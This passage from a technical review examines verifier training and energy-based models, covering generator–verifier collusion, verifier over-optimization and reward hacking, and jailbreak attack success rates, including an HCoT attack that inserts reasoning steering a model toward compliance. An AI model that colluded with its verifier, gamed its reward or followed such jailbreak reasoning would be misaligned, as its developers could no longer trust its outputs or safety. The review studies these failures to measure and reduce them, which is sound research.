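The other failure is the empty solution loop. If the verifier trains on pairs of wrong solutions, the generator may start producing empty or obviously wrong programs, which are easy to reject and so earn the verifier a high reward. Singh and colleagues describe this as the generator and verifier colluding. But in their design the rating reward applies to the text of the rating, so it can affect the solutions only indirectly, through the weights that the generator and verifier share. Using an answer key for the solving reward therefore doesn't rule out this kind of failure.

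Their fix is to train only on pairs with at least one correct solution. The drawback is that the model isn't trained to compare two wrong solutions. If only one of 16 candidates is correct, 105 of the 120 possible pairs contain two wrong solutions.

The table shows the jointly trained model's gains in percentage points. Every system that selects chooses among 16 candidates.

| Comparison | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 | CodeContests |
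|---|---|---|---|
| Single answers, against solving-only training | +2.9 | +2.7 | +8.7 |
| Tournament for both, against solving-only training | +3.6 | +1.9 | +8.9 |
| Tournament, against joint training with individual scores | +6.5 | +6.8 | +7.3 |

The first two rows are nearly the same. Joint training made the model better at programming, and its advantage hardly changed when both models selected among their solutions. This gives little evidence that the training made selection itself more effective, although a stronger generator also leaves less room for selection to help.

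The third row has a similar complication, because both the training and the selection method differ. The untrained model already gained 4.3 points on LiveCodeBench v5 and 6.7 on CodeContests from using the tournament instead of individual scores, so much of the difference in the third row may come from the tournament.

Another experiment by Singh and colleagues supports the argument for training on current outputs. They trained a model on the same two tasks but took all the verification examples from the original model before training began. It did worse on all three benchmarks. The comparison between the joint runs and the solving-only model was also fair, since the joint runs used four solutions and four ratings per problem and the solving-only model used eight solutions.

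None of these comparisons uses more than 16 candidates or includes programs written to deceive the verifier. The two collapses are still relevant to robustness because they occurred under ordinary training pressure, and the remedies address only those two failures without making the verifier's judgements harder to exploit in general.

### Using a reference solution to train the verifier

An answer key shows that a solution is wrong, but not where it goes wrong. Wu and Raghunathan's self-trained verification method uses a reference solution to help locate the error. The idea is that a model that can't find a flaw by itself often can when it can compare the solution with a correct one.

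The method uses the same model in two roles:

1. The generator attempts a training problem.
2. The student verifier, which sees only the problem and the attempt, writes a criticism and a verdict.
3. The teacher, which is the same model with the reference solution added to its prompt, gives its own probabilities for each next token of the student's text.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

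A second reward for correct verdicts keeps the student's judgements accurate. At test time, the student works without a reference.

The reference solution comes from outside the generate-and-verify loop, so it can reveal mistakes that the generator and verifier share. The student can still miss similar mistakes on new problems, but it has at least been trained to find errors that it would otherwise have approved.

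Wu and Raghunathan tested this with Qwen3-8B in the same 20-round loops that had stagnated without training. On hard mathematics problems that the model originally solved at least occasionally, final accuracy was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with the untrained one. On problems it had never solved in 32 attempts, accuracy reached 5.5%, about twice that with the untrained verifier. In the paper's summary, they claim that accuracy on hard mathematics roughly doubled, which is true only of this second group.

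The gains in science were much larger. Accuracy on the hardest questions rose from 2.1% with the untrained verifier to 21.0%, and on the rest from 11.4% to 42.4%. Qwen3-235B, a model about 30 times as large, scored 8.0% and 23.6%, but it had only one attempt at each question.

Other ways of training the verifier helped much less with mathematics. Rewarding only correct verdicts helped slightly. Training the model to imitate criticisms the teacher wrote in advance didn't help. Wu and Raghunathan think this is because the model trains on the teacher's text but has to continue its own text at test time.

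This study partly measures stability. Training the verifier reduced the tendency of scores to rise when accuracy did not. When the trained and untrained verifiers accepted the same share of solutions, those the trained verifier accepted were three to five times as likely to be correct, and its acceptances became more reliable over the rounds.

This is good evidence against one form of over-optimization, but only over 20 rounds. When Wu and Raghunathan compared the loop with best-of-n, they picked from the solutions that the verifier accepted. A verifier used this way only accepts or rejects, so by Iyengar's formula the comparison couldn't show the decline that ranking by score produces.

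The trained verifier doesn't need to share the generator's weights. A separate 4-billion-parameter verifier, trained the same way, brought the 8-billion-parameter generator to 26.4%, close to the 27.4% it reached with a verifier of its own size. This suggests the training signal matters more than whether the model judges itself.

Wu and Raghunathan then trained the generator inside the loop, with the verifier frozen. The reward depended on whether the generator's final answer matched the key, so training did not directly reward it for getting the verifier's approval. They started from a generator that no longer improved with ordinary reinforcement learning. Its first-attempt accuracy without any verifier rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the easier group and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest.

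Much of this improvement didn't need a reference solution. Across both groups, first-attempt accuracy rose from 23.7% to 31.2% with the trained verifier and to 29.8% when the generator criticized its own work. After 20 rounds, the gap was wider, at 43.3% against 39.4%. With more rounds, the chance that at least one of many loops had a correct solution peaked and then declined, and the peak came later for harder problems.

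### Checking the verifier's objections

Some problems have no reference solution, and a reference is less useful when a valid proof can look very different from it. A verifier rewarded only for its verdicts can also correctly reject a bad proof but point to an error that isn't there. A generator that relies on this criticism may then try to fix a step that was already sound.

DeepSeekMath-V2, which Shao and colleagues introduced in November 2025, adds a second check for this purpose. As Wu and Raghunathan describe it, a separate model called a meta-verifier grades the verifier's criticism, and the grade becomes part of the verifier's reward. The verifier therefore has to find a real fault as well as reach the right verdict. The meta-verifier is trained on human ratings of criticisms, so here too the correction comes from outside the loop.

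Wu and Raghunathan tried the same idea in their own setup and found little effect. They used GPT-5.2 because they had no access to the original meta-verifier, so their result is only weak evidence against DeepSeek's version. The meta-verifier could also make mistakes, and a verifier trained against it for long enough might learn to write objections that only sound real. Testing this would require checking whether human experts agree with the objections as the meta-verifier's grades rise.

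### A test against hostile prompts

Among these training studies, only *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly tests a model against attackers. Its method, SInternal, trains a model to judge whether its own answers are safe. At test time the model answers hostile prompts without a separate verification step, so the experiment tests whether practice at judging answers makes the model write safer ones.

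The researchers started with three open reasoning models, which had 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters and limited safety training. Each model wrote eight answers to every training prompt. For harmful prompts, the researchers kept one safe and one unsafe answer where the model had produced both. Claude 4 Sonnet then judged each answer against a list of safety concerns and explained its verdict. The researchers used about 6,000 examples to train the models to reproduce these judgements. None of the examples trained them to respond to a harmful request.

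The table gives attack success rates in percent for the 8-billion-parameter model. STAR-1 is a standard method that trains on safe answers. The last two columns show the effect of reinforcement learning that rewards safe answers, with and without SInternal beforehand.

| Attack set | No added training | STAR-1 | SInternal | Reinforcement learning only | SInternal, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
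| StrongREJECT | 44.7 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.0 |
| Fortress | 51.2 | 26.2 | 18.6 | 14.8 | 2.8 |
| WildJailbreak | 48.4 | 18.4 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| Trotter | 37.9 | 34.3 | 26.3 | 14.4 | 11.1 |
| HCoT | 100 | 100 | 94 | 94 | 38 |

Training on safe answers did slightly better on StrongREJECT, which contains plainly harmful requests, but SInternal did better on disguised requests. Some of SInternal's training prompts also came from WildJailbreak, so the Fortress result is better evidence that the effect extends to unfamiliar attacks. The model still answered 92% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, down from 96%.

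Yi Zhang and colleagues swapped the training data of the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models to test whether it matters that each model trains on its own answers.

| Model and attack set | Trained on its own answers | Trained on the other model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, StrongREJECT | 1.6 | 3.8 |
| 8B, Fortress | 18.6 | 20.4 |
| 8B, WildJailbreak | 13.6 | 19.6 |
| 7B, StrongREJECT | 7.0 | 9.6 |
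| 7B, Fortress | 22.6 | 27.4 |
| 7B, WildJailbreak | 21.6 | 27.6 |

Attacks succeeded less often in all six cases when the model had trained on its own answers. Because the swap went both ways, this can't be explained by one set of answers being better. The differences are small, however, compared with the drop in attack success from 48.4% to 13.6% that the training as a whole produced in the 8-billion-parameter model. Most of the benefit came from learning to judge answers with Claude's help, regardless of which model wrote them, and a smaller part came from the answers being the model's own.

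Most of the improvement on Fortress depended on the explanations. When the researchers trained the largest model on the verdicts alone, its attack success rate there rose from 19.2% to 46.8%, not far below the 52.6% it had without any added training. When they left out only the verdicts, the rate hardly changed on Fortress but rose from 0.6% to 7.3% on StrongREJECT.

Yi Zhang and colleagues suggest that the training works by getting the model to check its planned answer while it reasons. In one test, the share of cases with such a check rose from 16.0% to 50.4%, and 99.2% of the answers that followed a check were safe. But their figures imply that the safe share also rose among answers without a visible check, from about 17% to 58%, so checking can't be the whole explanation.

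These tests used existing sets of attacks that weren't adapted to the trained models, and the attacks targeted the models' answers, not their verdicts. Brown and colleagues attacked a generator and evaluator together by trying to produce harmful answers that the evaluator would classify as safe, but nobody tried this on the trained models.

The HCoT results suggest that a stronger attacker would do much better. HCoT, which inserts reasoning that leads the model toward compliance, still succeeded 90% to 94% of the time against the three models trained with SInternal alone. Adding reinforcement learning lowered this to between 38% and 64%. That was lower than when reinforcement learning began from any other starting point the researchers tried, but still high for an attack that was not designed for these models.

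## Energy-based models that generate by verifying

In the training studies, one network learned to write solutions and to judge them, but as two separate tasks. An energy-based model learns only to judge. It gives each candidate a score, called energy, that is lower when the candidate better matches the input. To generate, it starts with a random candidate and repeatedly changes it to lower the energy. Gladstone and colleagues think that merging the two tasks avoids the failures of best-of-n selection.

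### How lowering the energy produces an output

If a network's energies fit the data exactly, they determine how likely one candidate is relative to another for the same input $x$:

$$\frac{p(y_1\mid x)}{p(y_2\mid x)}=e^{E(x,y_2)-E(x,y_1)}.$$

If probability is proportional to e^(-energy), a candidate with energy 2 is about 20 times as likely as one with energy 5. This comparison needs only the two energies, whereas computing either candidate's probability would require a sum over every possible output, which is usually infeasible. Gladstone and colleagues don't train their energies to fit probabilities exactly, so the energies give at best a ranking.

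Their Energy-Based Transformers use a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, as the energy function. For text, the candidate is a full set of probabilities for the next token, one for each of the 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary. It starts out random, and each step moves it downhill:

$$\hat y_{i+1}=\hat y_i-\alpha\,\nabla_{\hat y}E_\theta(x,\hat y_i)+\eta_i.$$

Here $x$ is the preceding text, $\hat y_i$ the candidate after $i$ steps, $\theta$ the network's weights, $\alpha$ the step size and $\eta_i$ optional random noise. The gradient $\nabla_{\hat y}E_\theta$ points in the direction in which the energy rises fastest, so subtracting it lowers the energy.

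When the model selects among descents from several random starts, it does so for each token. Best-of-10 here therefore means choosing among ten predictions of the next token rather than ten finished answers.

Selecting the lowest-energy prediction fails when a bad prediction has lower energy than the good ones. Suppose that 95% of random starts lead to a good prediction with an energy of 1.0, and the other 5% lead to a bad one with an energy of 0.9. Selection then returns the bad prediction whenever at least one start finds it, which happens 5% of the time with one start, 10% with two and 40% with ten. Using the same network as generator and verifier does not by itself prevent this.

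### How Energy-Based Transformers learn

Training uses ordinary text, without any labels for good and bad predictions:

1. Take a passage and start from a random prediction of its next token.
2. Run two or three steps of descent on the energy.
3. Compare the final prediction with the token that actually came next, using the same loss as an ordinary language model.
4. Trace the error back through the descent steps, and adjust the weights so that the same descent would end closer to the right token.

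The last step needs gradients of gradients, which makes training compute-intensive. Gladstone and colleagues estimate that training with two descent steps takes about 6.7 times as much computation as training an ordinary transformer of the same size.

The loss depends only on where the descent ends, not on how the energies of two finished predictions compare, although selection relies on that comparison. The energies will still be in the right order if the gradient points toward the right token throughout the region between the two predictions. But training shapes the gradient only in regions its descents have passed through, and elsewhere a bad prediction can have a low energy by accident.

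Gladstone and colleagues train on more of the energy landscape in several ways. Random noise pushes the descent off the direct path, so the network also learns from candidates it would otherwise never reach. A replay buffer stores predictions from earlier descents and continues from them later, which imitates a longer descent and shapes the energy near its minimum. Randomizing the step size and number of steps keeps the network from learning an energy that works for only one fixed route.

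Each technique was tested by removing it. The table shows the percentage improvement in perplexity compared with using the minimum amount of computation. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and a perplexity of 30 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 30 tokens. The text came from Dyck Languages, a benchmark that tests whether a model closes brackets in the right order.

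| Training | Longer descent | Longer descent and selection |
|---|---|---|
| All techniques | 7.19 | 18.7 |
| Without noise | 17.2 | 17.0 |
| Without replay buffer | 14.8 | 17.8 |
| Without random number of steps | 0.00 | 9.65 |
| Without random step size | −1.47 | 0.19 |

Random step sizes were essential. Selection added 11.5 points when training included noise and nothing when it didn't, but the model trained without noise got nearly the same total improvement from a single long descent. Much of the gain from selection therefore seems to make up for noise having made the single descent less effective. Each percentage is relative to that model's own starting point, so we can't tell from the table which model ended up with the best predictions.

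### The claim about adversarial samples

Gladstone and colleagues argue that earlier systems ran into adversarial dynamics because they kept the verifier and generator separate. Their claims about combining the two vary in strength. In their discussion, they write that self-verification "sidesteps" the adversarial instabilities that Ma and colleagues and Huang and colleagues reported. Earlier in the paper, they write that the combination "resolves" adversarial issues, but in an appendix they claim only that the models become "less adversarial" with scale.

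The claim is plausible because an Energy-Based Transformer's training includes the search. If descent leads to a bad prediction, the loss is high and training changes the energy function. A separate reward model usually learns from a fixed set of examples, and nobody corrects it when a search finds something it overrates. The argument for training a verifier on the generator's current mistakes is similar, but in an Energy-Based Transformer the correction reaches every step of the search.

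However, the argument covers only the descents that occur in training. It doesn't directly cover choosing among finished predictions or running a longer descent on unfamiliar text.

The most direct evidence comes from comparing a choice among 10 candidates with a choice among 2 at different points in training. Early on, choosing among 10 was little better than choosing among 2, and sometimes worse. Gladstone and colleagues think this is probably because the model had found an adversarial sample. As training continued, the advantage of 10 over 2 grew, and choosing among 10 did worse less often. The test used held-out text from the same collection as the training data.

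A related test compared the best of 5 candidates with no selection. On Dyck Languages, the improvement in perplexity rose from 4–8% early in training to 10–14% later, but this trend did not appear on the other benchmarks. Gladstone and colleagues suggest that perplexity may not be a completely linear measure. That is possible, but on other kinds of text, selection may also improve less with training.

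### What these tests can detect

Ten candidates are too few to test for most of the failures in earlier work. Cobbe and colleagues' separate verifier did harm only beyond 400 solutions, so it would also have looked free of the problem at ten. The number of candidates at which hacking begins is also very sensitive to small improvements in the verifier. If that number rose from below ten to above ten, that would explain the improvement Gladstone and colleagues saw, even if the adversarial samples remained.

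The improvement with more training data isn't specific to combined models either, since Khalaf and colleagues saw something similar with separate reward models. Gladstone and colleagues compare their model with an ordinary transformer that has no verifier, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from combining the networks and how much from having a verifier at all. To show that combining them helps, one would have to train a separate verifier on the same text, let it choose among the same predictions, and find that it did worse than the combined model.

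Perplexity penalizes confident mistakes heavily, so it should rise when a low-energy prediction puts nearly all its probability on the wrong token. But a perplexity test normally conditions each prediction on the true preceding text, so it doesn't measure how a mistake affects later tokens. When a model generates a proof or program, one wrong token could cause errors in everything that follows.

Some of the benefit of selection may also come from differences in convergence rather than from catching errors. After only a few steps, some descents will have gone further than others, and the candidate with the lowest energy may simply be the one closest to finishing. Choosing it would improve perplexity even if the energy function could not tell a right answer from a convincing wrong one. Comparing only fully converged descents would help to separate the two effects.

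The models were also very small. The largest Energy-Based Transformers, with about 800 million parameters, were used to measure how quickly the models learn. The tests of selection used the smallest size, with about 6 million parameters outside the token embeddings. (One table in the paper lists a larger size for these tests, but with the learning rate for the smallest size.) Models this small can't solve the problems people usually use to test verifiers, which is one reason Gladstone and colleagues measured perplexity.

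They then extrapolated the Dyck Languages trend to the amount of data used to train Llama 3, about 1,000 times as much by their estimate, and projected potentially massive gains from self-verification. This is a long extrapolation from tiny models and a trend that appeared on one benchmark. It is also weak evidence of robustness, since average performance can rise even as failures increase.

The experiments did not include attackers. An attacker who could submit candidates directly wouldn't be limited to the predictions that descent reaches from random starts. Access to the network would make the attack even easier, because the model already computes the gradient needed to find low-energy candidates.

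The results are good evidence that selection by energy became more reliable with training. The failure shrank but may still occur with larger numbers of candidates, so the evidence supports "less adversarial" but not "resolves".

### Replications and follow-up

Gladstone and colleagues presented the work as an oral paper at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. A personal blog post, *Energy-Based Transformers*, reported that no independent lab had published a replication ten months after the paper. Another post with the same title, *Energy-based Transformers* (2025), described the tuning and regularization as non-trivial. Gladstone and colleagues acknowledge that badly chosen settings often made training unstable and that they couldn't train with more than two or three descent steps.

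*OpenEBFM* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, is the closest thing to an independent test at larger scale. Pu, Lu and colleagues trained energy-based language models with 268 million to 1.03 billion parameters on up to 10 billion tokens. With the same amount of training text, these models predicted new text better than GPT-style models of the same depth.

This supports the idea that energy-based training can work for language, but it doesn't replicate self-verification. Pu and colleagues use the energy to adjust an internal state, which a separate output layer turns into the next token. The model takes one descent step from one random start, so it has no candidates to choose from. Pu and colleagues also left out the noise because training was more stable without it. In Gladstone and colleagues' ablation, selection stopped helping when training had no noise, so the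 version that is easiest to scale may be poor at self-verification.

*Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026), by a Stanford researcher, leaves open whether energy-based models make fewer errors than ordinary language models of the same size, trained with the same data and compute. The post proposes converting an existing language model into an energy-based one instead of training from scratch. This would also be a useful way to test self-verification, since it could give the energy function a generator strong enough to produce plausible wrong answers.

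### When the descent settles on a wrong answer

A later model, described in *Energy-Based Reasoners* (Chen, Gladstone and colleagues, 2026), addresses wrong answers more directly. It uses an energy function to guide gradient descent on an internal state, which the network then converts into an answer. The descent stops when the gradient becomes small, and the model uses the same energy to choose the best of several results. It solved 99.9% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, with 345 times less computation at test time than the next-best model.

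William Chen and colleagues note that a descent can converge on a wrong answer, as earlier models of this general type had done. They therefore add a term to the training loss. Let $r$ be the average relative change in the state over the last few steps. The model converts it to a convergence score,

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\delta-r)/\kappa}},$$

where $\delta$ is the threshold for counting as converged and $\kappa$ sets how sharp the threshold is. Training pushes $p$ toward 1 when the answer is correct and toward 0 when it is wrong. Right answers should then become stable, while wrong ones keep moving.

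This is a sensible correction, though like most of the joint training studies, it relies on an answer key. It still doesn't directly train the model to give right answers lower energy than wrong ones, because $r$ measures movement rather than how low the energy is. Sudoku is also a favourable test, because each puzzle has a single solution that a short program can check. At 99.9% accuracy, selection has hardly any room to help or harm.

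### The Transformer Energy-Based Model

Lee, Gladstone and Du (2026), in *Scaling Transformer Energy-Based Models for High Quality Image Synthesis*, use a different kind of training that deals with low-energy bad outputs explicitly. Their Transformer Energy-Based Model generates an image by 40 steps of noisy descent during training. The main part of the loss is

$$E(z^+)-E(z^-),$$

where $z^+$ is a real image in compressed form and $z^-$ is one that the model has just generated. Minimizing it lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of the model's own. If the descent finds a strange image with a low energy, that image becomes a training example of what to avoid.

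Gladstone and colleagues argued in 2025 that methods of this kind scale poorly because there are too many possible bad outputs to cover. The new model's results suggest that covering only the bad outputs its own search finds can be enough. It reached an FID of 3.82 when generating 256-pixel ImageNet images of a requested class, better than several diffusion models without guidance.

This training protects the model only against searches similar to those it was trained on, and Lee and colleagues also ran the descent for longer. The table compares the results with those of DiT, a diffusion transformer, at three strengths of classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the features of the requested class.

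| Model and setting | FID (lower is better) | Inception Score | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-based, 40 steps | 7.63 | 106.0 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Energy-based, 60 steps | 3.82 | 176.2 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Energy-based, 80 steps | 4.72 | 221.1 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| DiT, no guidance | 9.62 | 121.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| DiT, guidance 1.25 | 3.22 | 201.8 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| DiT, guidance 1.5 | 2.27 | 278.2 | 0.83 | 0.57 |

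After 60 steps, the Inception Score kept rising while FID got worse. Ma and colleagues had reported the same pattern when separate verifiers selected images, and it was one of the problems energy-based models were supposed to avoid.

Precision rose to 0.81 at 80 steps while recall fell, which points to a loss of variety rather than over-optimization, where the energy keeps falling as the images get worse. Guidance has the same two effects on DiT, and people usually regard that as an ordinary trade of variety for quality. Lee and colleagues also interpret their result this way.

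The model's sampling method should also reduce variety. Exact sampling from an energy function would preserve variety however long it ran, because it adds enough noise to keep moving between different kinds of image. The standard noise size for a step size of $\eta$ is $\sqrt{2\eta}$, which is about 32 for Lee and colleagues' step size of 500, but they use noise of size 0.05. Their procedure is therefore much closer to pure minimization, and a longer run concentrates the images in the regions of lowest energy even if the energy function has no errors.

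Past 60 steps, the set of images matched the real collection less well, but nothing in the table shows that individual images looked worse. The table therefore shows over-optimization only if the true score measures how well the set matches the collection. Human ratings of the lowest-energy images would be a better test, since all four measures depend on the features of image-recognition networks and could miss the same faults.

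The energy-based model seems to trade recall for precision less efficiently than DiT. At 60 steps it has the same recall as DiT at guidance 1.5, but lower precision and a worse FID.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether the energy rises on unfamiliar images, which matters for attacks. With ImageNet as the familiar set, the average AUROC over four other image collections was 0.717, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.904 for plants and animals but only 0.636 for one set of scenes, on which DiT did slightly better. The energy carries information about familiarity, but nobody had altered these photographs to lower it.

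There is also some evidence that energy statistics can be a poor guide to image quality. *Learning Through Energy Refinement and Manifold Projection* (2026) compared ways of choosing a checkpoint of an energy-based image model. The checkpoint with the largest energy gap between real and generated images had the worst FID of those tried. This result is about choosing between checkpoints rather than outputs, but both choices use energy as a proxy for quality.

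### Keeping the energy function separate

Energies can be added, which makes it easy to combine a learned judgement with fixed rules. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) gives the example of placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. A network can learn an energy for a single row, and summing it over all rows, columns and diagonals gives an energy for the whole puzzle.

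Manchingal, Kalia and colleagues (2026), in *Distributional Energy-Based Models for Uncertainty-Aware Structured LLM Reasoning*, use this property in a verifier that is entirely separate from the generators. They argue nearly the opposite of Gladstone and colleagues, namely that an independent verifier is safer because its judgement doesn't fail whenever the generator's reasoning does. Four language models write eight candidates each, and the system returns the one with the lowest total energy:

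$$E(x,y)=\mu(x,y)+\lambda\sum_j w_j C_j(x,y).$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of five learned energies. Each $C_j$ is an exact check, such as whether a trip stays within its budget, and equals zero when the candidate passes. The weights $w_j$ and $\lambda$ set how much the checks count.

The learned part has 149 million parameters and trains on pairs of a correct output $y^+$ and an incorrect one $y^-$ for the same problem, with the loss

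$$\log\big(1+e^{\mu_k(x,y^+)-\mu_k(x,y^-)}\big)$$

for each of the five energies $\mu_k$. This directly teaches the order on which selection depends, which the training of Energy-Based Transformers leaves to follow from the descent.

Averaging five energies helps only as far as their errors differ. If each ranks a pair correctly with probability $q$, and the correlation between their verdicts is $\rho$, Manchingal and colleagues calculate that even an unlimited number would be right with probability of about

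$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{q-1/2}{\sqrt{q(1-q)\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $q=0.6$, the limit is about 74% at a correlation of 0.1 and 61% at a correlation of 0.5. They therefore gave the five parts different structures and training samples, though all five share one underlying network.

The table compares the verifier with other ways of choosing among the same 32 candidates. MuSR contains questions about long stories, TACO is a programming benchmark, and Knights and Knaves is a set of logic puzzles. For TravelPlanner, the figure is a violation score, so lower is better.

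| Benchmark | Random choice | Majority vote | Energy-based verifier | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.7% | 97.3% | 97.0% | 98.5% |
| MuSR | 56.3% | 64.4% | 67.7% | 86.1% |
| TACO | 46.6% | 36.4% | 88.6% | 100% |
| Knights and Knaves | 58.7% | 56.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
| TravelPlanner | 0.231 | 0.096 | 0.046 | 0.028 |

The learned energy contributes less than the two best results suggest. On Knights and Knaves, the added check is a perfect verifier, and the strongest generator alone solved every puzzle. On TACO, a baseline that generated one answer without random sampling solved 86.4% of the 88 problems, two fewer than the energy-based method.

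On TravelPlanner, the exact checks alone had a violation score of 0.038, compared with 0.046 for the exact checks combined with the learned energy and 0.058 for the learned energy alone (lower is better). Since the score counts broken rules, a method that checks only the rules has an advantage. Two Claude judges rated the combined system's plans above those with the fewest violations, so the learned energy may have improved something the rules don't cover.

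Separation did not prevent the verifier from relying on formatting. On TACO, it first learned to recognize which generator had written a program by its formatting, and gave lower energies to the more accurate generator's style. Manchingal and colleagues confirmed this by swapping styles, then retrained the last layers on balanced data to reduce the effect. On MATH-500, a verifier trained on GSM8K chose correct answers 65.6% of the time, compared with 68.4% for random choice. They also attribute this result to learned formatting signals.

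The verifier's uncertainty, measured by how much the five energies disagreed, was also unreliable on some tasks. On MuSR, disagreement was slightly more common for right answers than for wrong ones, so abstaining when the energies disagreed would have made the results worse. Abstaining did help on TravelPlanner, where declining to answer the 40% of problems with the most disagreement raised the share of plans without any violation from 28.0% to 36.7%.

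An attacker could easily exploit formatting errors of this kind by copying the favoured style without improving the program. The exact checks don't have this weakness, but they cover only the rules someone has written down, and they depend on the system reading the plan correctly. Manchingal and colleagues did not test hostile candidates or check whether performance declines when the pool grows beyond its usual size. They also did not compare their verifier with one that shares the generator's weights, so their results don't show whether a separate verifier is safer than the combined model that Gladstone and colleagues propose.
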